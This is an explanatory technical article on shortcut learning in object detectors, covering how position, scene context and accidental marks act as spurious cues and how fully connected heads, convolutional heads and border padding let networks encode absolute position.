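# Shortcut learning in object detectors: absolute position, scene context and other spurious cues

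## What is a shortcut in an object detector?

An object detector is a program for finding every object of certain chosen kinds in an image. For each object it detects, it returns a box (four numbers that give the object's position and size), a class such as "cow" or "bus", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Users can set a threshold to discard detections with low confidence. Cars, security cameras and wildlife surveys all use detectors. Nearly all detectors are now neural networks trained on images in which people have drawn the boxes by hand. COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset that much of the field uses for training and testing, has 118,000 training images with about seven marked objects in each.

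Training rewards a network for correct boxes and labels, regardless of which cues it used. To detect a cow, it can use the pixels that show the cow (the local evidence), the meadow around it, or its position in the frame, since photographers tend to centre their subject. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a detector relies on cues like the meadow or the position, which can let it score well in tests but miss a cow on a beach or near the edge of the frame.

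### The parts of a detector

Detection is harder than putting one label on a whole image because, as *Fast R-CNN* (2015) explains, a detector has to process many candidate locations and localise each object accurately. In most designs, a backbone first turns the image into a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers about one region. The grid is commonly 32 times coarser than the image in each direction, so an image of 640 by 640 pixels becomes 20 by 20 cells. A head then turns these features into class scores and boxes.

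A two-stage detector first finds regions that might contain an object of any kind, then classifies them. The best-known example is Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). Its first stage slides a small network over the feature map in windows of 3 by 3 cells. At each position, the network starts from nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, it outputs a score for "object" against "no object" and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit. A typical map has about 2,400 positions and so more than 20,000 anchors. A few hundred of the resulting boxes go on as proposals to the second stage, which uses the features inside each proposal to predict the class and correct the box.

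One-stage detectors skip the proposals. The detector in *You Only Look Once* (YOLO; Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and makes each cell responsible for any object whose centre falls in it. Each cell predicts two boxes, each with a confidence score, and one set of probabilities for 20 classes, so a single pass produces 98 boxes per image. YOLO ends in two fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each grid position, whereas Faster R-CNN's proposal network applies the same weights everywhere.

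Attention-based detectors put a transformer, a network in which every element can draw on every other, between the backbone and the output. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) built the first widely used one, DETR, in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. It has a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries. Each query gathers information from the whole feature map, and a small network turns the result into either one class and one box or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one query, which trains the model to report each object once. DETR predicts box coordinates relative to the whole image, whereas Faster R-CNN predicts them relative to an anchor. A later variant, Deformable DETR, restricts attention to a few sampled places to run more efficiently, as *Where, How, and When* (2026) describes it.

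The receptive field, the area of the input image that can influence one unit of the network, determines how much of the scene can affect a given score. Ren and colleagues report receptive fields 171 and 228 pixels across for the proposal networks on their two backbones. An object 60 pixels across fills about 7% of the larger field, so most of what can influence its score lies outside it. For YOLO and DETR, the receptive field is the entire image. Context, meaning everything outside the object, can therefore influence the output of all three designs.

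Let f be the network, x the input image and T a shift. The network is translation equivariant if f(Tx) = T f(x), meaning that the output shifts by the same amount and is otherwise unchanged. It is translation invariant if f(Tx) = f(x), meaning that the output does not change. A good detector needs equivariance for the box and invariance for the class and the confidence. The literature mixes up the two terms. Ren and colleagues call their proposals "translation invariant" because a proposal moves along with its object, which is equivariance as defined here. They add in a footnote that the property holds only up to the network's stride, the number of image pixels between neighbouring cells of the feature map. At a stride of 32, a 32-pixel shift moves the feature map by one cell, while a 10-pixel shift changes the values in the cells.

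A detector with exact translation equivariance could not use absolute position, meaning an object's location relative to the image frame, as a cue. It could still use context. If the whole scene shifts, including the cow and the grass, the detector gives the same output at the shifted location. But if only the cow moves, from the grass up into the sky, the contents of the receptive field change and the score can change too.

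### How researchers score detectors

A predicted box seldom matches the hand-drawn one exactly, so researchers measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At an offset of 50 pixels, it falls to 0.33. A detection counts as correct when its IoU exceeds a set threshold. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) contrasts the two usual conventions. The Pascal VOC benchmark uses a threshold of 0.5, while COCO averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, in ten steps according to *The Big Data Myth* (2023).

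The standard summary score is average precision (AP). *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the procedure for COCO. For each class, the evaluator sorts all detections by confidence and matches them to real objects in that order. A matched detection is a true positive (TP), an unmatched detection is a false positive (FP), and an unmatched object is a false negative (FN), or miss. *Few-Shot Object Detection* (2024) defines precision as TP / (TP + FP) and recall as TP / (TP + FN). Computing both at each step down the sorted list gives a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under it. The mean AP over classes is called mAP.

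Suppose a test set has four cows, and the detections on the detector's list are, in order, correct, correct, wrong and correct. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. Beyond that it counts as zero, because the detector never finds the fourth cow. The AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. It doesn't show whether the missing cow was the small one, the one at the edge or the only one on a beach. AP also covers all confidence thresholds, whereas a working system must use just one. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) found that AP can hide a large loss of recall when an object's background changes.

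### Shortcuts and the cues behind them

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. Some rules work only on the training images. Shortcuts also work on new images from the same source, which is what an ordinary test set contains, but they fail when a correlation they depend on no longer holds. The intended solution should still work when the data differ systematically from the training data.

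"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which each image shows a star or a moon. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and location. Testing a network on similar images can't show which rule it learned. A three-layer fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance on test images in which location no longer predicted the category.

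If cows stand on grass in most training images, grass predicts "cow", and a network that relies on it can classify cows very well until one appears somewhere else. The photographs behind this example come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial tagging service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". This illustrates the problem well, but it is only a handful of pictures, and the service labelled whole images without returning boxes.

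Object detectors may rely on scene context even though they also have to draw a box around each object. The box makes it harder to arrive at "cow" from grass alone, as an image tagger can, because the grass may cover half the picture and the box has to fit the animal. *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (2021) considers the idea that detectors might therefore depend less on context, but its experiments point the other way. They altered an image until a single anchor gave a high probability for a chosen class, with no constraint on the other anchors. The chosen object appeared, and other objects that commonly occur with it appeared around it. This hints that context raises scores but doesn't show by how much, because an image made to maximise a score is very different from a photograph.

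Scene context could cause several kinds of error in a detector. The local evidence may be enough to place a box but too weak to name the class, in which case the scene can decide between "cow" and "horse". The detector may also get the box and class right but miss the animal because its confidence on sand falls below the threshold. Context could also lead it to place a box where there is no object. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled an empty green landscape as a herd of grazing sheep. A detector with the same fault would have to put its boxes on particular rocks or bushes.

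The cues fall into a few groups:

- **Absolute position** is the place in the frame, as with the stars and moons.
- **Context** covers the background and the other objects. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the case of keyboards, which nearly always come with monitors. A classifier may then respond mostly to the monitor: take the monitor out of the image and the score for "keyboard" drops, take the keyboard out and the score stays high.
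- **Accidental marks** have no tie to the object outside the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues cite a system for finding pneumonia in X-ray scans that could tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the image. The hospital's rate of pneumonia did much of the rest.

The groups overlap. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured square to the lower right corner of some of the dog pictures in a classifier's training set. As the share of marked dogs grew, the classifier did worse on ships with the square and on dogs without it. The square is an accidental mark, but it was always in the same corner, so these results don't show whether the classifier relied on the mark itself, its position or both.

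### When a cue is legitimate

A camera may film the same stretch of motorway for years. Vehicles appear on the road and never in the strip of sky at the top of the image, so a detector makes fewer mistakes if it gives low scores there. If a storm then turns the camera by twenty degrees, or the operator copies the model to another bridge, the same rule makes the detector miss vehicles. The rule works while the scene is stable, but becomes a shortcut when someone relies on it in a different scene.

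This problem arises in practice with wildlife cameras. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) reports that most systems for labelling their pictures had been trained and tested at the same camera locations. That test is sensible for a project that will leave its cameras where they are, but it shows little about how well a model will work at new sites without further training.

Context is often useful, and *FOCUS* (2021) cites a large body of work that deliberately builds it into recognition systems. Redmon and colleagues report that YOLO made less than half as many background errors (boxes drawn where there is no object) as the two-stage detector Fast R-CNN. They attribute this to YOLO's access to the whole image. The explanation is plausible, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that access.

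In satellite images of a disaster area, neighbouring buildings usually share the same degree of damage. According to *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026), such context "helps on average and hurts on the exceptions". A detector meant to find the one collapsed house in an intact street has to get those exceptions right. Whether a cue is legitimate therefore depends on where the detector will run and which errors matter there. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they place the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder".

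### The same pixels, different scores

Bayes' rule shows why training favours such cues. The odds that a box contains a cow, given its pixels, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable those pixels are if the box contains a cow than if it doesn't. Suppose it is 20, which is fairly strong local evidence.

Where half of such boxes hold a cow, the prior odds are 1, the posterior odds are 20, and the probability of a cow is 20/21, or about 0.95. Where only 5% of them do, the prior odds are 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, the posterior odds are 20/19, and the probability is 20/39, or about 0.51. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed for posterior odds of 20.

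| Boxes that hold a cow | Prior odds | Odds after the pixels | Probability | Ratio needed for odds of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 20/19 | 0.51 | 380 |
| 1% | 1/99 | 20/99 | 0.17 | 1,980 |

The cow's pixels are the same in every row, but a detector that followed this rule would report the cow in the first two rows and miss it in the third, given a confidence threshold of 0.25, the value that Zlotnikov and colleagues used. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* mentions a real-time system with a threshold of 0.8. At that threshold, the detector would report the cow only in the first row.

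If 5% is the true rate, 0.51 is the right score and 0.95 would be overconfident. The usual classification loss is lowest when the score equals the probability of the class given everything in the input, so a network that can learn the prior lowers its loss by doing so. The score becomes wrong when the rate changes. Suppose cows filled 5% of such boxes on sand in the training images, but fill half of them at a coastal farm where the detector is later used. The correct score for the same pixels is now 0.95, but the detector still gives 0.51. Conversely, if a detector learned a prior of 50% and is used where the rate is 5%, only about half of the cows it reports at 0.95 are really there.

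The example is simpler than any real detector. It assumes that the pixels and the place are independent once we know whether there is a cow. That assumption fails when the place affects how the pixels look, as it can with fog or a camera's blurred corners. Networks also don't do this multiplication as a separate step, and their confidences are often poor estimates of probability.

### Three claims to keep apart

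Suppose a detector finds 90% of the pedestrians in the middle of the frame and 70% of those at the left edge. Saying that it "uses position" combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The two percentages show that performance varies with the cue, but not why. The pedestrians at the edge may also be smaller, cut off by the frame, or blurred by the lens. Beery and colleagues' experiments with wildlife cameras show how hard it can be to isolate a cause. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations and tested it both there and at nine new ones. On whole images, the error rose from 19% at the familiar locations to 41% at the new ones. When they trained and tested a classifier on images cropped to the animals' boxes, which removes most of the background, the error rose from 8% to 20%, a larger proportional increase. Reliance on the wider scene therefore can't be the whole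 explanation. Their detector, a Faster R-CNN, lost 6 to 7 points of mAP at the new locations, from about 77, and that gap alone doesn't identify a cause either.

*The network encodes the cue.* Its internal features contain information about position or context. Researchers check this with a probe, a small model trained to predict, for example, a cell's row from its feature vector. If the probe succeeds, the information is available at that layer, but the head may not use it.

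*The network uses the cue* if its output would change when the cue changed and everything else stayed the same. Showing this requires changing the cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes such a test on classifiers trained on recordings in which a target sound came with a particular companion, such as birds with wind or cars with male speech. The same trained model was tested with and without the companion. For four pairs, recall fell when the companion was absent. For the fifth, dogs with a ticking clock, removing the clock made no significant difference, so as far as this test can tell, the model did not use the correlation even though it was in the training data.

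A detector that uses a cue must encode it, because information that never reaches the features cannot change the output. However, a detector can encode a cue without using it, and a difference in performance does not prove that it does either. A detector can also depend heavily on a cue and show no weakness in an ordinary test if the cue is right in every test image.

An intervention tests a cue well only if it changes little else. Moving a pedestrian from the middle of a photograph to its edge changes both his absolute position and what is next to him, so either could explain a drop in the detector's score.

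## How do fully connected and convolutional heads differ in what they can learn about position?

A detector can use absolute position only if some part of it treats different places in the frame differently. A fully connected head, like the one in the first YOLO, can do this most directly because it has separate weights for each place. A convolutional head can't do it by itself, since it applies the same weights everywhere. YOLO's designers switched to a convolutional head in the next version.

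### The two heads as formulas

Number the cells of the feature map from 1 to P. Let x[p] be the feature vector in cell p, and y[q] the head's output for cell q, such as the score for "cow" there. With a single layer, the two heads are:

```
Fully connected:   y[q] = b[q] + Σ W[q,p] x[p]    (sum over all cells p)
Convolutional:     y[q] = b    + Σ K[d] x[q+d]    (sum over a few offsets d)
```

The fully connected head has a separate set of weights W[q,p] for each pair of input cell p and output cell q, and a separate bias b[q], a constant added to the output, for each output cell. The convolutional head uses one bias and one kernel K for all output cells, and the kernel's weights depend only on the offset between the input cell and the output cell. A 1 by 1 kernel covers only the cell itself, and a 3 by 3 kernel also covers its eight neighbours.

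Any convolutional head can be written as a fully connected one in which W[q,p] equals K[p−q] within the kernel's reach and zero elsewhere, and all the biases are equal. But not every fully connected head can be written as a convolutional one. A fully connected head can apply a different test for a cow in each cell, since W[1,1] need not equal W[2,2]. It can also link two particular cells at opposite ends of the image and give each cell a different starting score.

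The convolutional head can do none of this. If its input shifts by s cells, so that cell p now holds x[p−s], the output for cell q becomes b + Σ K[d] x[q+d−s], which is the old output for cell q−s. The head is therefore translation equivariant, except at the borders, where the kernel extends past the input. The design of a fully connected head doesn't enforce this property, so the head has it only if training produces equal biases and weights that depend only on p−q.

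This result applies only to the head. If the features already vary with position, as they can when zero padding marks the image border, a convolutional head will pass that variation on to its output.

Ren and colleagues describe the last layers of Faster R-CNN's proposal network as fully connected, but by the definitions used here they form a convolutional head. These layers apply the same weights at every location of the feature map, and the code implements them as 1 by 1 convolutions.

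### Four cells, with objects in three of them

In this example, a one-dimensional image has four cells and a single feature, x[p], which is 1 if the pixels in cell p look like a cow and 0 otherwise. Every training image has one cow, in cell 1, 2 or 3 and never in cell 4. For each cell q, the head outputs a logit y[q] (the logarithm of the odds), which 1/(1 + e^−y[q]) converts to a probability. The target is 1 for the cow's cell and 0 for the others.

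Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For the fully connected head and the usual classification loss, the gradient of W[q,p] is

```
(predicted probability at q − target at q) · x[p]
```

Since x[4] is 0 in every training image, the four weights on x[4] get zero gradient and keep their starting values, which we can take to be 0. Suppose training brings W[1,1], W[2,2] and W[3,3] to 8, leaves the weights between different cells at 0, and brings all the biases to −4. A cow in cell 2 then gets a logit of 4, or a probability of 0.98, and an empty cell gets −4, or 0.02. A cow in cell 4 gets a logit of −4 + 0 · 1 = −4, the same as an empty cell.

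The convolutional head with a 1 by 1 kernel has one weight, k, whose gradient sums the contributions from all four cells. The head learns k = 8 from cells 1 to 3, so it outputs −4 + 8 = 4 in cell 4.

| Cow stands in | Fully connected head | Convolutional head |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, 2 or 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cell 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A test set drawn from the same source as the training set has no cows in cell 4, so both heads get a perfect score on it.

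In a real feature map, cell 4 contains sky or grass features rather than all zeros, so the weights that read it do receive gradients. But each gradient is a multiple of some background feature vector, and the target for cell 4 is always "no cow", so the weights on features that only cows produce don't change. If cows share a feature with the background, such as a brown texture, the head may even learn to treat that feature as evidence against a cow in cell 4. Adding a second layer doesn't help, because the gradient of every first-layer weight that reads cell 4 still contains the factor x[4].

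### Context and frequency in the extra weights

The weights between different cells can hold a context cue. For example, a fixed camera might film a pasture with a water trough in cell 1, and cows might often drink from its far end, in cell 3. If the head has a second feature for "trough", training raises the trough weight in W[3,1] whenever the trough is present and the score for cell 3 is too low. If that weight reaches 2, it can help on a foggy morning, when the cow's own pixels may leave the logit at 0. The trough then raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88. But it also raises the logit when no cow is in cell 3, for example from −4 to −2, which increases the probability from 0.02 to 0.12.

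If the farmer moves the trough to cell 2, W[3,1] contributes nothing, because that weight links cell 1 to cell 3. A convolutional head whose kernel reaches two cells to the left can learn that a trough two cells to the left makes a cow more likely, but it applies this rule everywhere, so a trough in cell 2 raises the score in cell 4. A convolutional head can therefore use context, but it can't tie that context to a fixed place. A 1 by 1 head can't link cells itself, although the backbone has usually mixed information from neighbouring cells by then.

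The biases can store how often objects occupy each cell. If x[p] = 0 means that the pixels give no evidence either way, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the frequency f in the training images, which makes the bias ln(f/(1−f)). This is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for a cell that holds an object in 80% of the images, and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 for a cell that holds one in 10% of them. On a blank image, this head predicts an object with a probability of 0.8 in the first cell and 0.1 in the second. A convolutional head has one bias for both cells, so its lowest-loss prediction for each is their average frequency of 45%, a logit of −0.20.

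These biases are the logarithms of the prior odds in Bayes' rule. The head adds the evidence from the pixels to them, so the same cow can score above the threshold in one cell and below it in the other.

A uniform grey image gives inconclusive evidence of such a prior in a real detector. If the scores differ between cells, the detector's output depends on position. The difference could come from the head's biases or from the backbone, whose features for a grey image are not zero and can differ near the borders.

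### The first YOLO

The architecture diagram in the YOLO paper shows a last convolutional feature map of 7 by 7 cells with 1,024 channels. A fully connected layer turns this map into 4,096 numbers, and a second one turns those into the 7 by 7 by 30 output. Each cell has 30 output values, ten for its two boxes and 20 for the classes. The first fully connected layer has 50,176 inputs and 205.5 million weights, and the second has 1,470 outputs and 6.0 million weights.

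| Head | Inputs and outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO's two fully connected layers | 50,176 to 4,096 to 1,470 | 211.5 million |
| One 1 by 1 convolution with the same output | 1,024 to 30, repeated in each cell | 30,720 |

YOLO's fully connected head has nearly 6,900 times as many weights as a 1 by 1 convolutional head. Part of the difference comes from its hidden layer of 4,096 numbers, which the 1 by 1 head lacks. The rest comes from giving every position its own weights. Each hidden number can depend on every cell of the feature map, and each output can depend on all 4,096 hidden numbers, so YOLO's receptive field is the whole image.

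If each output has the usual bias, the last layer also has 30 constants per cell, enough to store separate class frequencies for each of the 49 cells. Redmon and colleagues trained YOLO with squared error on linear outputs, not logits, so a class bias that stored a frequency of 80% would settle near 0.8 instead of 1.39. Their loss counts classification errors only in cells that contain the centre of an object. If no training object had its centre in a certain cell, that cell's 20 class outputs would get no training signal, which is the same problem as with cell 4 but on the output side.

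They also randomly rescaled the training images and shifted them by up to 20% of the image size. This works against position-specific learning because it moves objects into cells where the original photographs had none. The input was 448 pixels wide, so the largest shift was about 90 pixels, or 1.4 cells of the 7 by 7 grid. Such shifts would have fixed the four-cell example. In the 7 by 7 grid, they spread what the network learns to neighbouring cells, but a class that always appeared at the bottom of the frame would still have stayed in the lower half.

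Redmon and colleagues presented the global view as an advantage, writing that YOLO "reasons globally about the image" and implicitly encodes contextual information about classes. As evidence that YOLO and Fast R-CNN make different mistakes, they used YOLO's detections to rescore Fast R-CNN's. This raised mAP on Pascal VOC 2007 from 71.8 to 75.0, whereas combining Fast R-CNN with other versions of itself added at most 0.6. The result is good evidence that the errors differ, but again it doesn't show that context is the reason.

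"You Only Look Once" comes closest to the question of position in its discussion of paintings. Detectors trained on photographs were tested on finding people in art. YOLO's AP for people was 59.2 on photographs and 53.3 on works by Picasso. For R-CNN, an earlier two-stage detector, the figures were 54.2 and 10.4. The paper attributes YOLO's result to its modeling of the size and shape of objects, the relationships between them and "where objects commonly appear". Position-specific weights can store where objects commonly appear, and that knowledge could carry over to paintings if painters place people in the frame much as photographers do. But the paper also attributes R-CNN's drop to its method for proposing boxes, which suits natural images, and that could account for much of the gap. The experiment did not test whether moving a figure within a painting changed YOLO's score.

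So YOLO's head could learn position, and its designers believed that it had. Their experiments don't show that it used position to decide.

### Why YOLOv2 dropped the fully connected layers

*YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) replaced the fully connected layers with convolutions and anchor boxes, mainly because offsets from an anchor are easier for a network to learn than coordinates. The paper doesn't mention translation or position bias.

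A head with shared weights produces the same output for the same features, so it can't by itself distinguish a cow on the left of the image from an identical one on the right. YOLOv2, the detector in *YOLO9000*, solves this by adding the grid cell's column number to the head's prediction. The head predicts a value t for the horizontal position within the cell, and the detector computes the horizontal box centre as σ(t) + c, where σ squeezes t into the range from 0 to 1 and c is the column number. Absolute position enters through c, after the learned weights have been applied, and affects the box's location but not its class score.

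The change also let the detector accept images of different sizes. A fully connected layer with 50,176 inputs works only with a 7 by 7 map, whereas a convolution can run over a map of any size. During training, Redmon and Farhadi changed the input size every ten batches, using sizes from 320 to 608 pixels. The same set of weights then scored 69.0 mAP at 91 frames per second on 288-pixel images, and 78.6 mAP at 40 frames per second on 544-pixel images.

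The step away from fully connected layers barely changed accuracy, with mAP going from 69.5 to 69.2, but recall rose from 81% to 88%. The same step also introduced anchors, removed a pooling layer and changed the grid from 7 by 7 to 13 by 13, which raised the number of boxes from 98 to more than a thousand. The extra boxes are a likely reason for the higher recall. The comparison does not test whether the new head was less sensitive to position, because the test images had the usual mix of positions.

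Redmon and Farhadi chose an input size of 416 pixels instead of 448 so that the feature map would have an odd number of cells, and therefore a single centre cell, because large objects tend to be in the middle of a photograph. The head can't learn a separate rule for that cell because all cells share the same weights, but the cell's position still makes it responsible for many large objects.

Ren and colleagues made the argument from translation by comparing their proposal network with an older one called MultiBox. MultiBox had a fully connected output layer with 800 fixed reference boxes, so it did not guarantee the same proposal when an object moved. That layer had 6.1 million weights, against about 28,000 for the output layer of Faster R-CNN's proposal network. Ren and colleagues expected the smaller layer to be less likely to overfit on small datasets such as Pascal VOC, which is plausible,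 but they present this only as an expectation.

### Heads in current detectors

Recent YOLO detectors no longer use the original YOLO head. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two heads that share a backbone. The model relies on standard convolutional operators, and both heads make dense predictions over feature maps. During training, one head can match several predictions to an object and the other only one, so the second doesn't need the usual step of deleting duplicate boxes at test time. The small versions of YOLO27 are also convolutional and predict from two feature maps, one fine and one coarse, according to *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026).

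Detectors in the DETR family end in layers that look fully connected. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) describes the original ones as a single linear layer for the class and a small network for the box. These layers act on each object query's vector, not on a grid of cells, so none of their weights are tied to places in the image. Information about position enters earlier, through the queries and the attention.

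Some two-stage detectors still use fully connected layers. *Beyond Classification* (2026) compares detectors of dividing cells in tissue images, including a Faster R-CNN whose second stage has two fully connected layers with 1,024 channels each. Their input is a 7 by 7 grid, like YOLO's, but it covers one proposed box instead of the whole image.

### A fully connected head that reads a crop

The second stage of a two-stage detector resamples the features inside each proposal to a fixed grid, such as 7 × 7. The top left cell covers the top left corner of the box, wherever the box lies in the image. If a cow and its box move together from the middle of the image to the edge, the head receives nearly the same 49 feature vectors. Any differences come from changes in the surroundings, border effects and small resampling errors. The head's weights can therefore store that a cow's legs are at the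 bottom of its box, but not that cows stand in the lower half of photographs. The head also has no separate bias for each position in the image.

In *Rethinking Classification and Localization for Object Detection*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained two detectors on COCO with the same backbone, one with each kind of head. The fully connected head had two layers. The convolutional head had five residual blocks (short stacks of convolutions whose input is added back to their output), followed by an average over the 49 cells. On the 5,000 validation images, the fully connected head reached 36.8 AP and the convolutional head 35.9.

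The two detectors generate different proposals, so we can't tell from AP alone what each head does better. To compare the heads directly, Wu and colleagues gave both the same boxes. They placed about 14,000 proposals around every real object, using windows of various sizes whose IoU with the true box ranged from 0 to 1. They sorted these into 20 bins by IoU and, for each bin, measured the classification score and the IoU of the box after the head corrected it.

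The fully connected head's scores followed the IoU more closely, especially for small objects. It gave higher scores to boxes that covered the object well, which matters because AP depends on the order of the scores. The convolutional head corrected boxes better once the proposal had an IoU above 0.4. Wu and colleagues think both results arise because the fully connected head has separate weights for each part of the box, which help it tell a whole object from a piece of one but make it less robust at working out how far the box is off.

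To check this, they measured how alike the outputs were in different cells of the grid. For the convolutional head, they measured the angle between the output vectors of every pair of cells and averaged the results over many objects. The fully connected head produces a single vector of 1,024 numbers with no grid, so they split its first weight matrix into 49 parts, one for each cell, and applied each part to its own cell. The resulting outputs were much less alike across cells than those of the convolutional head. Comparing the 49 parts of the weight matrix with each other showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the head had learned different weights for different parts of the box.

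The second comparison supports their explanation better than the first. In the first, five blocks of convolutions give neighbouring cells overlapping inputs, which would make their outputs similar regardless of any effect of sharing weights.

They then built Double-Head, a detector that takes the class from a fully connected head and the box from a convolutional one, and compared it with the other combinations:

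| Class from | Box from | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | The same head | 36.8 |
| Convolutional | The same head | 35.9 |
| Fully connected | A second fully connected head | 37.3 |
| Convolutional | A second convolutional head | 33.8 |
| Convolutional | Fully connected | 32.6 |
| Fully connected | Convolutional | 38.8 |

The last two rows have the same parts with the tasks swapped, yet they differ by 6.2 points, so a larger network alone can't explain the difference. Depth also matters. With a single block in the convolutional head, Double-Head was slightly worse than the ordinary detector, and adding a second block brought most of the gain. A deeper version with retuned losses reached 39.8 AP. Training both heads on both tasks and combining their class scores raised that to 40.3.

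Wu and colleagues call the fully connected head "spatially sensitive", but their experiments are about position within the box. They never compare objects at the centre of the frame with objects at its edge, so the term doesn't mean that the head favours certain parts of the image. The head could still learn a context cue inside the crop, although they didn't test for this. For example, the bottom row of a cow's box often includes some grass, and a fully connected head has separate weights for that row.

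### Totals and vertical bands

A fully connected layer can also ignore the layout of the map. If it gives one channel the same weight in every cell, that part of its output depends only on the channel's total over the whole map, which is a global feature. An example comes from a network that chooses moves for a simulated mouse in a maze, rather than from a detector. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. The network ends in fully connected layers, and one channel in the last convolutional layer before them had a high total when the path to the cheese led up. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, a high total still went with an upward move about 95% of the time, although the cheese usually wasn't in that direction. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%. This shows that the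 later layers use the channel, but it doesn't prove that they simply add it up.

In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the first fully connected layer takes the last convolutional map directly as input. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) shows that this layer's weights vary strongly with vertical position, so the same features contribute differently to the next layer depending on their height in the image. Most later classifiers have no separate weights for each position at the end, because they average each channel over the whole map, which removes the layout before the last layer. In these networks, the weights of the last convolutional layer form horizontal stripes. Its filters strongly encode which features are above others but hardly distinguish left from right.

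Petrov and colleagues suspected that the stripes are a learned way to preserve information about vertical layout that the averaging would otherwise destroy. They tested this on a simplified classifier. When they trained it on images rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the pattern comes from the photographs, not a fault in the code. When they removed the averaging and let a fully connected layer read all 49 cells, the stripes disappeared, but that layer had 49 times as many weights and the network overfitted its training set. When they averaged only along the rows, which preserves the height of each feature, the stripes vanished from the last convolutional layer but, to their surprise, appeared in the one before it.

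The rotation had the same effect in three well-known classifiers, and removing the averaging eliminated the stripes in two of them but not in VGG19. These measurements of classifier weights don't show how much accuracy depends on the vertical layout. They do suggest that a network without position-specific weights in its head benefits from encoding position, and that it can do some of this in its convolutional layers.

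## How can a network made only of convolutions tell where in the image it is?

A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, but a filter centred on the outermost cells of an image reaches past the edge. The network must either skip those cells or make up values for the missing ones. Either way, it processes the border differently from the middle, and it can learn to infer absolute position from that difference.

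### Three ways to handle the border

A filter 2k + 1 cells wide (three cells when k = 1) can be applied to a one-dimensional map of n cells in three ways. *Valid* convolution applies the filter only where it fits entirely inside the map, so the output has n − 2k cells. *Same* convolution centres the filter on every cell of the map, which requires k cells of padding on each side and gives n output cells. Most image networks use *same* convolution with zero padding, a border of zeros. *Full* convolution applies the filter wherever it overlaps the map at all, which requires 2k cells of padding on each side and gives n + 2k output cells.

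Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, counted how often each input cell takes part in the computation (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). As the filter slides past a cell in the middle of the map, the cell meets each of the 2k + 1 weights once. Near the border it meets fewer. Under same convolution with zero padding, the count for cell a is

```
C(a) = a + k            for the first k cells
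C(a) = n − a + k + 1    for the last k cells
C(a) = 2k + 1           for all other cells
```

With k = 1, cell 1 meets only two of the three weights. It would meet the third if the filter also stopped at cell 0, but that cell lies outside the map. For a map of six cells and a filter of three, the counts are:

| Type of convolution | Output cells | Uses of cells 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 |
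| Same, zero padding | 6 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Same, circular padding | 6 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Full, zero padding | 8 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Circular padding fills the extra cells with values from the opposite side of the map, so cell 1 is multiplied by its missing weight when the filter reaches the far end. This makes the counts equal, but the filter treats the left and right edges of the image as if they touched.

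From these counts, Kayhan and van Gemert conclude that valid convolution makes it easiest for a network to exploit position, that same convolution with zero padding also allows it, and that the other two do not. But the counts don't include the values in the padding, which also matter.

### Four cells again

A filter that copies each cell's right neighbour, y[q] = x[q+1], moves the whole map one cell to the left. With zero padding, an object in the last cell, [0,0,0,1], becomes [0,0,1,0], while an object in the first cell, [1,0,0,0], becomes [0,0,0,0] because the 1 moves off the map. Global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each channel, then outputs 1 for the object on the right and 0 for the one on the left. The output therefore depends on the object's position, even though the filter uses the same weights everywhere and the pooling ignores position.

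Full convolution prevents this because the 1 lands in one of the extra output cells, so the maximum is 1 in both cases. With circular padding, the 1 wraps around to cell 4, and the maximum is again 1.

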